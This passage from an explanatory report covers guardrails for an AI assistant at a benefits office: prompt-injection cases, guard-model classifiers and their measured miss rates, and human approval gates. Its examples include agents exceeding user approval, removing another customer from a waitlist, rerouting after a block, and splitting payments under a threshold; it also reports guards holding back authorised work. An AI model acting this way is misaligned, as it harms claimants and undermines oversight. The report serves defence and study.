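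The average risk score fell by about half. The score runs from 0 to 1, and some attacks could score 0.5 for partial success, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that half as many attacks succeeded. Each kind of attack that Ghosh and colleagues tested still succeeded fully at least once, and they conclude that defences in the prompt are not enough on their own. They didn't measure whether the instruction made the assistant less useful, for instance by causing it to omit links that a reader needed.

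The assistant's tools could only search and read, so a successful attack could spoil a report but not move money. Halving the risk is worthwhile when a failure means a stray link. Payments are different, because an attacker can keep trying and may need only one success. Suppose an injected letter works 10% of the time and an instruction reduces that to 5%. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten letters works falls from 65% to

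1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The payment limits should therefore assume that the instruction will sometimes fail.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing an action

A stronger design prevents untrusted text from choosing the action or the recipient at all. For a landlord's letter, it could work as follows.

1. Ordinary software, or a model that sees only the caseworker's request, fixes the plan: read the letter, extract the rent, compare it with the claim and draft a decision.
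2. A second model reads the letter. It has no tools and can return only the fields in the plan, such as the monthly rent and the date.
3. Software labels these values as untrusted and keeps the label on anything calculated from them.
4. The policy engine accepts an untrusted value as evidence for a draft, but refuses to use one as a recipient, a tool name or an approved amount.

A hidden instruction in the letter might mislead the second model, but that model has no field for a recipient and no tool for making a payment. Unlike an injection detector, this design doesn't have to recognise the attack. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) applies a related principle to agents in financial markets. Its system, SAGE-Fin, controls the boundary between financial context and authorised action, and ties each execution to a proposed action that it has re-derived.

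False facts can still get through. If the letter lists the rent as $900 and the tenancy agreement lists it as $700, the second model may return the letter's incorrect figure. A caseworker therefore has to compare the two documents before approving the decision.

The design also prevents the assistant from completing some legitimate tasks alone. A landlord who changes banks may write to give a new account number, and the engine will block its use. If 300 of the office's 4,000 monthly payments involved a new account, 7.5% would need a caseworker, who could confirm the change by phoning a number already on file. That much extra work seems reasonable for protecting payments. There would be much more of it for an assistant whose main job was to act on requests in emails. The office could measure the extra work by running a month of closed cases through the design and counting those that the assistant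 could no longer complete alone.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a partial form of this separation. In its "auto mode", the agent reads files and web pages, but the model that approves its actions doesn't see them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The company ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

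Those results provide less evidence about the separation than they seem to. Without auto mode's safeguards, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model. The effect of an approval layer was easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. OpenAI has since updated that review system. Anthropic doesn't report how many ordinary tasks each set-up completed in this test, so it is unclear whether the safeguards also reduced the agents' ability to do legitimate work.

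### Guard models that judge actions

Suppose a claimant has three claims, two of them empty, and a caseworker tells the assistant to tidy up the duplicates. The assistant is permitted to use the tool for closing claims, and all three claims belong to the right person. A rule cannot easily determine whether the caseworker meant all three claims or only the two empty ones, but a guard model can take the wording and context into account.

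Claude Code's auto mode uses a guard model to limit what the agent can do. With manual approval, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file. In auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team subscriptions in August 2026, the guard model, a classifier, decides instead. Anthropic tuned it to catch overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user would approve, and mistakes about how much an action will affect, both of which can happen without an attacker.

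Auto mode allows some actions without running the classifier. These include the use of read-only tools, actions covered by a user's narrow permission rules, and edits to files inside the project, which programmers can review through version control. The classifier checks everything else, such as commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

It works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same input and reasons step by step. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage had a false alarm rate of 8.5%, and the second reduced it to 0.4%. But the second stage also let through some dangerous actions that the first had caught. On 52 real overeager actions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, it rose from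 1.8% to 5.7%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification cannot affect its decision, and it does not receive the results of tool calls, which may contain injections. When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that the user had plainly requested. A drawback of the chosen design is that if the user never named a particular job, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a query from one the agent invented.

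After a block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. The system brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry, although false alarms add up over a long task.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change without saying that it may overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier may treat that request as permission to do so.

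### Why one test found 17% misses and another 81%

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on unclear permissions of this kind. They wrote 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the level of risk was not. The prompts covered four kinds of maintenance work, including cancelling jobs and restarting services. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised ones.

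Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an article about the study, gives the counts behind this figure: 115 misses, 27 correct blocks, 22 false alarms and 89 correctly allowed actions. The counts agree with the published percentages and show that the classifier judged 142 unauthorised actions.

| Test of auto mode | Bad actions tested | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
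|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | 0.4%, on a separate set of 10,000 real calls |
| Anthropic: synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | 0.4%, on the same separate set |
| Ji and colleagues: all actions | 142 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Ji and colleagues: only actions the classifier judged | 91 | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The classifier's incomplete coverage explains a small part of the difference. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. Judging by the counts, 51 of these edits were unauthorised, and each counted as a miss. Leaving out all 93 edits lowers the miss rate by about 11 percentage points, to 70.3%.

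The choice of cases probably explains most of the remaining difference. Anthropic took its 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so a person had already noticed something wrong. Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Auto mode missed 94.4% of the unauthorised actions when the prompt concerned a single object, and 77.6% when it concerned the widest group. Deleting one wrong item is harder to catch because it looks like ordinary work, while a mass deletion looks dangerous whatever the user said.

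Chance cannot explain the gap. Anthropic's sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval around its 17% of 52 cases runs from roughly 9% to 30%, well below the 73.8% to 87.4% interval that Ji and colleagues report. They attribute the gap to a different workload and do not think the two figures conflict. Some of their labels may be disputable, because a Claude model decided which actions were authorised and people then checked its decisions.

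Neither figure predicts the miss rate at a benefits office. A caseworker's request to close claim 4417 is hard to misread, whereas "sort out the duplicates" resembles Ji and colleagues' prompts. The office can reduce the classifier's misses by having staff choose the affected claims from a list before the assistant acts. It should also have the case-management system check every change to a claimant's record, whichever tool requests it.

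Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since Ji and colleagues' test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The tests used deliberate attacks, so the improvement may not carry over to vague requests from honest users.

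Anthropic also added "hard denies", categories of action that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to outsiders. In the company's own study, auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while paid testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Whose instructions count as permission

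The benefits office could not copy auto mode unchanged, because Claude Code treats the user's messages as the source of permission, which is reasonable when the user is a programmer working on her own project. In *Ajar*'s experiments, auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the user's input contained the instruction to make that call. At the benefits office, the user is often a claimant, who can request a payment but cannot authorise one. The office's guard model should therefore take permission from the caseworker's approved decision and treat the claimant's message as evidence.

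The same question arises when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if a user had written it, so the task appears authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task before handing it over, while the classifier still has access to the original user's request. It then checks the second agent's actions before returning the results, in case an injection has influenced them. If the benefits assistant asked another agent to read a landlord's letter, the policy engine should likewise trace any resulting payment request back to the caseworker's decision.

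The guard model should be able to stop an action that the policy engine allows, or refer it for review, but should not be able to approve an action that the engine refuses. Any action the guard model wrongly lets through will then still comply with the engine's fixed rules. For the duplicate claims, the engine could allow the assistant to archive a claim but not delete it, so a caseworker could restore the third claim if the guard model misread the request.

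## Approval by a person before an action is taken

The policy engine can check that a payment matches an approved decision, but it can't check whether the decision was right. The caseworker at the approval gate makes that judgement and can compare the draft with the payslip. The gate protects claimants only if she notices when a draft is wrong, and several experiments suggest that reviewers often miss such errors.

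### Which actions should wait

IMDA recommends that a person approve high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, and suggests letting users add their own limits, such as a maximum purchase amount. It counts sending a message and making a payment as irreversible, so a refusal letter from the benefits office should wait for approval, even though the claimant can appeal. IMDA's example of an unusual action is a delivery route twice as long as the median. The office could hold any payment more than twice the claimant's usual amount, and ordinary software can apply that rule.

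The list of actions that need approval should include those that harm someone other than the user. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published a notice about an agent that had removed another customer from a waiting list. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, the removal achieved what the user had requested, but the user hadn't approved it and the agent couldn't undo it. ASD (2026) recommends that a person review, approve and monitor agents' actions. At the benefits office, an agent that moves one claimant up the queue for emergency help makes someone else wait longer.

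*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an order for checking an agent's proposed actions. Rules that forbid actions run first, then rules that allow low-risk actions, and a person decides on any action that neither set of rules covers. Because the forbidding rules run first, nobody can approve a forbidden action by mistake.

### What the request must show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents that work with files, and found that problems with users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the user had approved a request that showed a command but not its effect. A few reports fell into both groups. In one of the 31 cases, the agent asked to run what looked like a routine set-up script, and approving the request authorised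 whatever code the script contained.

"Approve payment 88213?" would be just as uninformative at the benefits office. A useful request shows the claimant, the amount, the recipient, whether the account is new, and what information is missing. It also shows the income from the payslip next to the limit in the rule. It should say whether the office could reverse the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests.

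IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and avoiding long logs, but a short request can hide a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request itself looks normal.

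One study tested four kinds of request on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people in each group. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
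| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The summary's added benefit is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 3.8 points more. The summary also didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of steps, as reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either the log or the summary.

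The summary described the file's contents, and the reviewer had to judge whether sending it was allowed. Its facts came from a trusted record of events, which is safer than using the agent's own account. In a separate test, the monitor behind such summaries detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so reviewers would have had no warning about roughly one in nine.

A model's explanation is a poor substitute for evidence. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe why it acted. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The caseworker should therefore see the payslip itself.

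### Who may approve, and what happens on silence

In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, considers a person meaningfully involved in a decision if she can influence it before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A clerk who can only click "approve" does not meet this standard. IMDA also says that reviewers need expertise in the work itself.

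The benefits office should also prevent the caseworker who entered a new bank account from approving the first payment to it. The assistant must have no way to approve its own requests. AWS describes a design in which reviewers use a separate approval application that holds the credentials.

An action should not run if nobody answers the approval request. IMDA recommends denial by default when supervisors are unreachable, or when an agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. If a payment instead proceeded unless somebody objected by a deadline, it would go through unchecked whenever the reviewers were absent.

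However, an unanswered request can harm a claimant whose rent is due. The request could go to a deputy after two hours and then to a duty manager, who can make an urgent payment by hand. Expired requests should appear in a daily list, since otherwise a claimant might wait a week for a decision on a request that nobody has seen.

*Let the Agent Do It?* raises the question of what "deny" should mean when an agent can find another way. In an example from Anthropic staff's own use of Claude Code, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked it. The benefits assistant might respond to a denied payment of $900 by requesting two of $450, each below the $500 threshold for separate review. To prevent this, the engine should record that a caseworker denied October's rent on this claim and refuse every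 further request for it until she reopens the matter.

### Binding approval to what she saw

Because the policy engine ties each approval to one exact request, the approval screen must show that request. In AWS's version, the agent pauses and returns the function's name and parameter values, which the application shows to the reviewer. Hossain and colleagues also recommend repeating the check if any of these values change after the review.

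The documents behind the request can also change. When the caseworker opens a draft refusal, software can compute a hash, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single character. The software computes the hash again just before sending the letter. If the assistant has reworded a sentence, the codes differ and the software returns the letter to the caseworker. The office can check the payslips and rules behind the decision in the same way. A new payslip on Wednesday should also cancel an approval from Monday, but an unrelated upload, such as a photo of a broken boiler, should not.

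### Approving actions, plans or results

Approving each action gives the reviewer the most control. It suits the benefits office's letters and payments, because each one affects a particular person and the evidence for it fits on one screen. It works less well for an agent that takes 80 small steps, since the reviewer sees one step at a time and may lose track of their combined effect.

To approve a plan, the reviewer reads the intended steps before the agent starts. IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit a complex plan, which can be more productive than a yes or no. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently engage more with plans, but many of those rejections may have been about taste or method, so the difference doesn't prove that reviewers catch more dangerous steps this way. Reviewers also can't account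 for facts that emerge after they approve a plan. If the plan is "read the tenancy agreement, then pay the rent", the amount is still unknown at approval, so the payment needs its own check.

With auditing, the agent acts alone and a person examines its work afterwards. This suits reversible actions, such as adding a label to a case file. *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at a network company, argues for this kind of oversight but also illustrates its weakness. In its hypothetical example, an agent makes three other changes while repairing a network at night. The log doesn't flag them, and the person who reads it in the morning assumes that all is well.

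The benefits office can use all three. A caseworker approves every refusal and every first payment to a new account, a manager approves the plan for correcting 200 old files, and an auditor samples the labels each month.

### The test with 1,053 reviewers

Anthropic published a large test of human approval on 7 August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a prepared environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

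The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had blocked. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and both missed 110. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked the same share throughout.

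Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify a change to the product. The sample is large enough that chance can't explain the gap, but the design may have favoured the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command. The commands were also plainly dangerous, the kind the classifier is meant to catch. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, so the results don't show how much legitimate work each would have blocked.

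In the same article, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic acknowledges that most of these requests are probably safe, so high approval rates are weak evidence that users are careless.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic didn't assign users to the modes at random, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

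### Whether the result applies to caseworkers and clinicians

Ordinary people did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The study analysed 113 adults from outside the software industry who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked an average of 59.6% of those seven.

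Yan's requests were in plain language, and there were only 18 of them. More than a third of the actions were wrong, so participants were often reminded to pay attention. Even so, 30 of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. People evidently find it hard to refuse an unauthorised action that seems helpful.

Caseworkers differ from both groups because they know the rules and their decisions affect real claimants. If ten of them shared 1,000 payments a month, each would review about five a day, so they should tire less than someone who has just answered 50 prompts. But a wrong payment doesn't look dangerous. To spot one, a caseworker has to compare it with a payslip, whereas Anthropic's testers only had to read the command.

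Medical experiments are closer to this kind of work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the product was simulated.

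Other studies find the same tendency to follow AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites an 11.3% fall in clinicians' diagnostic accuracy when a model's predictions were systematically biased. Training seems to help. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a strong protective effect of training level among radiology residents, but only 20 took part, and they judged written cases rather than images.

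These experiments mostly measure errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* also describes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt her. For example, if the assistant never mentions that a claimant could get an extra payment for a disabled child, the caseworker may not think of it either. An approval gate can't catch this error because the assistant made no request for her to review.

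The evidence from public administration is more encouraging. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial (N = 4,681) with child-protection workers who decide which reports to investigate. Workers supported by an algorithm shifted investigations towards children at greater risk, but did not follow its predictions mechanically. Hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%. Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers and the algorithm together would be more efficient and equitable than the algorithm alone.

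The form of the advice may explain part of the contrast with the mammogram study. The child-protection algorithm gave workers a prediction to weigh along with everything else they knew, whereas the radiologists received a proposed answer. A finished refusal letter is more like a proposed answer. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a public algorithm register's entry for Avola, a tool that supports caseworkers' decisions, and warns that caseworkers may rely on the tool too much because they believe it simply "implements the law". The paper analyses hazards and does not study caseworkers' behaviour, but caseworkers could easily believe the same of the benefits assistant.

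The ICO saw similar behaviour among real employers. Hiring managers were supposed to review every applicant's score, but some concentrated on applicants marked green and only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The regulator treats such rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a manager confirmed them. At the benefits office, a caseworker might read the drafts that award money carefully and rush through the refusals.

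Anthropic's 13.6% is therefore a reason for caution about caseworkers, but not an estimate for them. The classifier's 89% is even less applicable to casework, because the classifier judges whether commands are dangerous and authorised, and Anthropic's test provides no evidence that the classifier could recognise a weekly wage recorded as a monthly one.

### What 1,000 reviews achieve

Suppose 1,000 of the office's 4,000 monthly payments need a new approval, while the rest repeat payments a caseworker has already approved. At six minutes each, the reviews take 100 hours a month. Suppose also that 20 of the 1,000 payments are wrong.

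| Share of wrong payments caught | Stopped | Paid by mistake | Hours of review per error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | about 3 | about 17 | 36 |
| 70% | 14 | 6 | 7 |

The review costs the same in both rows, so the office can't tell from its budget whether the review gives real protection. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers caught 67.5% of bad requests with a full log and 75.8% with a summary, so a catch rate of 70% is possible. But half of the requests in that study were bad, compared with one in 50 here, and reviewers who rarely see an error may well catch a smaller share.

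### How much approval to keep

One argument for human approval is accountability. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe several agents that together approve a payment by mistake, after which nobody can establish which agent caused the mistake. A named caseworker who understood the payment and could have stopped it can answer for the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly requires that an outcome be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A caseworker who had eight seconds and a reference number meets neither condition, and recording her name in the log merely shifts the blame onto her.

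Another argument for human approval is that people know things the system doesn't. A caseworker may remember that a claimant phoned about a violent partner and asked for no letters to be sent to the address they share. A claimant who wants to contest a refusal also needs someone who can reconsider it. The law may impose duties when no such person is involved. UK law requires specific safeguards for decisions of this kind only when they are solely automated, meaning that no person was meaningfully involved.

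The first argument for automating most approvals is cost. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service AI agent. The piece argues that a bank should be able to explain which risk each checkpoint controls.

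Asking for approval too often can also make people less safe, because staff may stop checking what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that practitioners clicked through familiar prompts out of habit, fatigue or time pressure, and some skipped review altogether. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

Automated reviewers can be too lenient or too strict. In Ji and colleagues' test, auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions. *DelegationBench* (2026), however, cites research in which models that judged proposed actions held back authorised work far more often than they allowed unsafe work. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, criticises commercial agents for offering opaque automated review as the only alternative to constant requests for approval. It recommends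 deterministic enforcement that requires little effort from users.

The benefits office can follow that advice for most of its work, because fixed rules can settle searches, repeat payments and changes to labels. But a caseworker should continue to decide whether somebody qualifies, because those decisions depend on facts that may be missing from the file, and a family can lose its home over a mistake. The caseworker needs enough time to make each decision properly. If the office can't provide that time, it should have the assistant draft fewer decisions.

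### Fewer requests and better ones

Anthropic's results suggest that people review better when they have answered fewer prompts. But in Yan's experiment, people didn't judge actions better when they received fewer requests. For one group of 44 people, a model handled eight routine actions and referred the other ten to them, including all seven that went too far. The group blocked those seven actions 53.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the group that had to review every action.

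A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they saw, and the group blocked only about 40% of such actions overall. The comparison isn't fully random, because Yan assigned all the later recruits to this group. Still, it gives the office little reason to let individual caseworkers write their own approval rules.

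With fewer requests, the office can spend more time on each. Suppose fixed rules select the 300 riskiest payments, including 16 of the 20 wrong ones. A caseworker who spends 12 minutes on each needs 60 hours. If she catches 70% of the wrong payments she reviews, she stops about 11 and nine go out, including four that no one reviewed. That is far better than reviewing every payment and missing 17 wrong ones, but worse than reviewing every payment well.

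*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking the reviewer for an independent judgement before showing the system's suggestion. For example, the caseworker could enter the monthly income from the payslip before the draft appears. If the assistant had multiplied a weekly wage by four, its figure would be lower than hers, and software would flag the difference. Entering figures separately takes longer, so the office should require it only for figures that decide the outcome.

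The same source recommends requiring a reason for agreement as well as disagreement. If only a rejection needs a written reason, a tired caseworker will find it easier to approve. The form should require a specific detail, such as the date of the payslip she checked, because caseworkers will soon start typing "OK" in a blank box.

### Override rates, response times and planted errors

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how long they take. Neither number is easy to interpret. Suppose 20 of 1,000 payments are wrong. A careful reviewer who rejects 70% of the wrong payments and 1% of the correct ones rejects about 2.4% of all payments. A careless reviewer who rejects only 14% of the wrong payments and 1% of the correct ones rejects about 1.3%. If each reviews only 100 payments a month, chance could easily hide the difference.

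Response times mainly help identify the worst reviews. Nobody can compare two payslips with a rule in eight seconds, but a caseworker who takes ten minutes may have been doing something else. The office should look for approvals that are too fast to be genuine, and check whether they become more common late in the day. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ markedly from everyone else's. These reviewers may be careless, or they may have noticed something their colleagues missed, so the office should read their cases before judging them. It should also keep separate figures for awards and refusals, given what the ICO found among employers.

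The office can measure the catch rate directly by adding invented cases with known mistakes to the queue, such as a net wage recorded as a gross one, and counting how many the caseworkers stop. The engine must be unable to execute a planted payment, even if a caseworker approves it. Staff should know that the office does this but not which cases are planted. If they catch 35 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%, which is precise enough to distinguish useful review from rubber-stamping.

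Anthropic's study also planted errors and exposed a weakness that approval rates alone would not have revealed. Planted errors might make reviewers more alert by making errors less rare, but the study did not test this, and the office shouldn't count on it. The office should also audit a small sample of real approvals, because invented mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones.

### Second reviewers

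A second reviewer adds another 100 hours of work for the office and helps most when the first is already good. If both catch 70% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, the second review cuts the number of wrong payments sent from six to about two. The number falls only from about 17 to 15 if both catch 14%.

When two reviewers check the same action, their mistakes are probably related. In Anthropic's study, the testers blocked six of the commands that the classifier missed, but would have blocked about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Two caseworkers who read the same misleading summary are likely to make the same error, especially if the second can see the first's approval.

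The second reviewer should therefore work from the original documents without seeing the first verdict. The office could reserve this second review for first payments above $500 to a new account. If there were 50 such payments a month, the extra work would take five hours a month.

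## Testing the guardrails together before release

Two guardrails can miss the same mistake, so the benefits office can't work out how safe its assistant is by multiplying their error rates. It has to test the guardrails together as well as separately, in an order that finds the faults that are easiest to fix first. It starts by testing each guardrail alone, then tests the assembled system, then runs a silent trial alongside staff, and finally releases the assistant in stages.

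### From single checks to the whole system

Faults are easiest to trace when a check runs alone, because no other component can be responsible. But checks that pass their own tests can still fail in combination. Suppose a redaction filter replaces every date of birth with a placeholder, and the policy engine refuses any payment request without a date of birth. Together they block every payment, even though each works as intended.

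For their security tests, Ghosh and colleagues ran NVIDIA's research assistant about 2,600 times without defences and 2,600 times with them, and recorded every step. An office needs both sets of runs, because an attack that fails with the guardrails on might also have failed without them.

IMDA recommends testing whether an agent calls the right tools, with the right inputs and in the right order, and whether it asks for approval when it should. An assistant that opened three strangers' files before giving a correct reply would pass a test that checked only the final answer. The test environment should behave like the real one but have no real consequences. The benefits office could use a copy of its case-management system, filled with invented claimants, and a payment service that records requests but sends no money.

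One of IMDA's case studies shows how to test access rights this way. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had a consultancy log in to its internal assistant through seven accounts with different permissions. The testers gradually moved each conversation towards forbidden subjects, such as a hotel's revenue when the account covered only property. They then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received, because they couldn't recognise a leak without knowing the true figure.

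Google and several Singapore agencies tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it entered personal details that the form didn't need. Its reasoning log showed that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had received. Testing only the finished form would have revealed the fault but not these causes.

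### Layers that fail together

Suppose three checks have miss rates of 20%, 50% and 30%. If they fail independently, a case that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Out of 1,000 bad cases, the number that gets past all three is

1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 30.

If the other two checks also miss the 200 cases that the best check misses, all 200 get through. The true number could be anywhere from zero to 200, and testing each check separately can't narrow that range.

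To measure the overlap, testers run every check on every bad case, even if an earlier check has already caught it. Ordinary logs don't contain this information because the first block ends the request, so testers switch off blocking, record each verdict, and count the cases that every check misses. If the first check missed 200 cases and the other two also missed 90 of them, that is 45%, compared with the 15% (30 cases) expected if the checks failed independently. Testers should also count the cases that only one check catches. A check that catches nothing the others miss adds delay and false alarms but no protection on that test set.

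Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks separately and in pairs on 560 agent actions that a guardrail should block. The checks were a layer of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, about 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 1.3% did. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independent errors would let 1.1% past both, but 5.2% got through.

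Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers,

n = ln P / ln g,

where P is the share of bad cases that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges, n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3, so the second judge was worth about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and one judge, n was about 2.1.

A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other checks. Three judges from one vendor together let through 32 of the 560 actions. Adding a fourth judge from another vendor stopped 13 of the 32, while adding the rules stopped 28, even though the rules alone had a higher miss rate than the fourth judge alone (13.9% against 9.8%). An extra pack of rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's miss rate to 11.1%, but stopped none of the actions that the three judges had let through.

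These last figures treat an action as not stopped if the judge referred it to a person. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions, so its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. The benefits office can get a more accurate estimate by using its caseworkers' measured catch rate. If they stop 70% of the bad cases that reach them, the judge and caseworkers together miss about 3.9%.

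Yang's results don't justify assuming that a few text rules will solve the problem. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of cloud-computing actions they weren't written for. In the main data, Yang found no detectable link between the rules' errors and the judges', but the intervals were too wide to establish independence. On another team's collection of risky code, the rules and the judges shared many more of their misses. The office should expect a deterministic check to add more than another judge would, and measure whether it does.

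### Why related models share errors

Some cases are hard for every check, which is enough to make independent designs fail together. Suppose half of all bad cases are easy, with a miss rate of 1% for each of two judges, and half are hard, with a miss rate of 20%. Each judge misses 10.5% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each half, they jointly miss

0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.20² ≈ 2.0%,

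nearly twice the 1.1% that their overall rates suggest. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how one measures it, and can't identify the cause of the rest.

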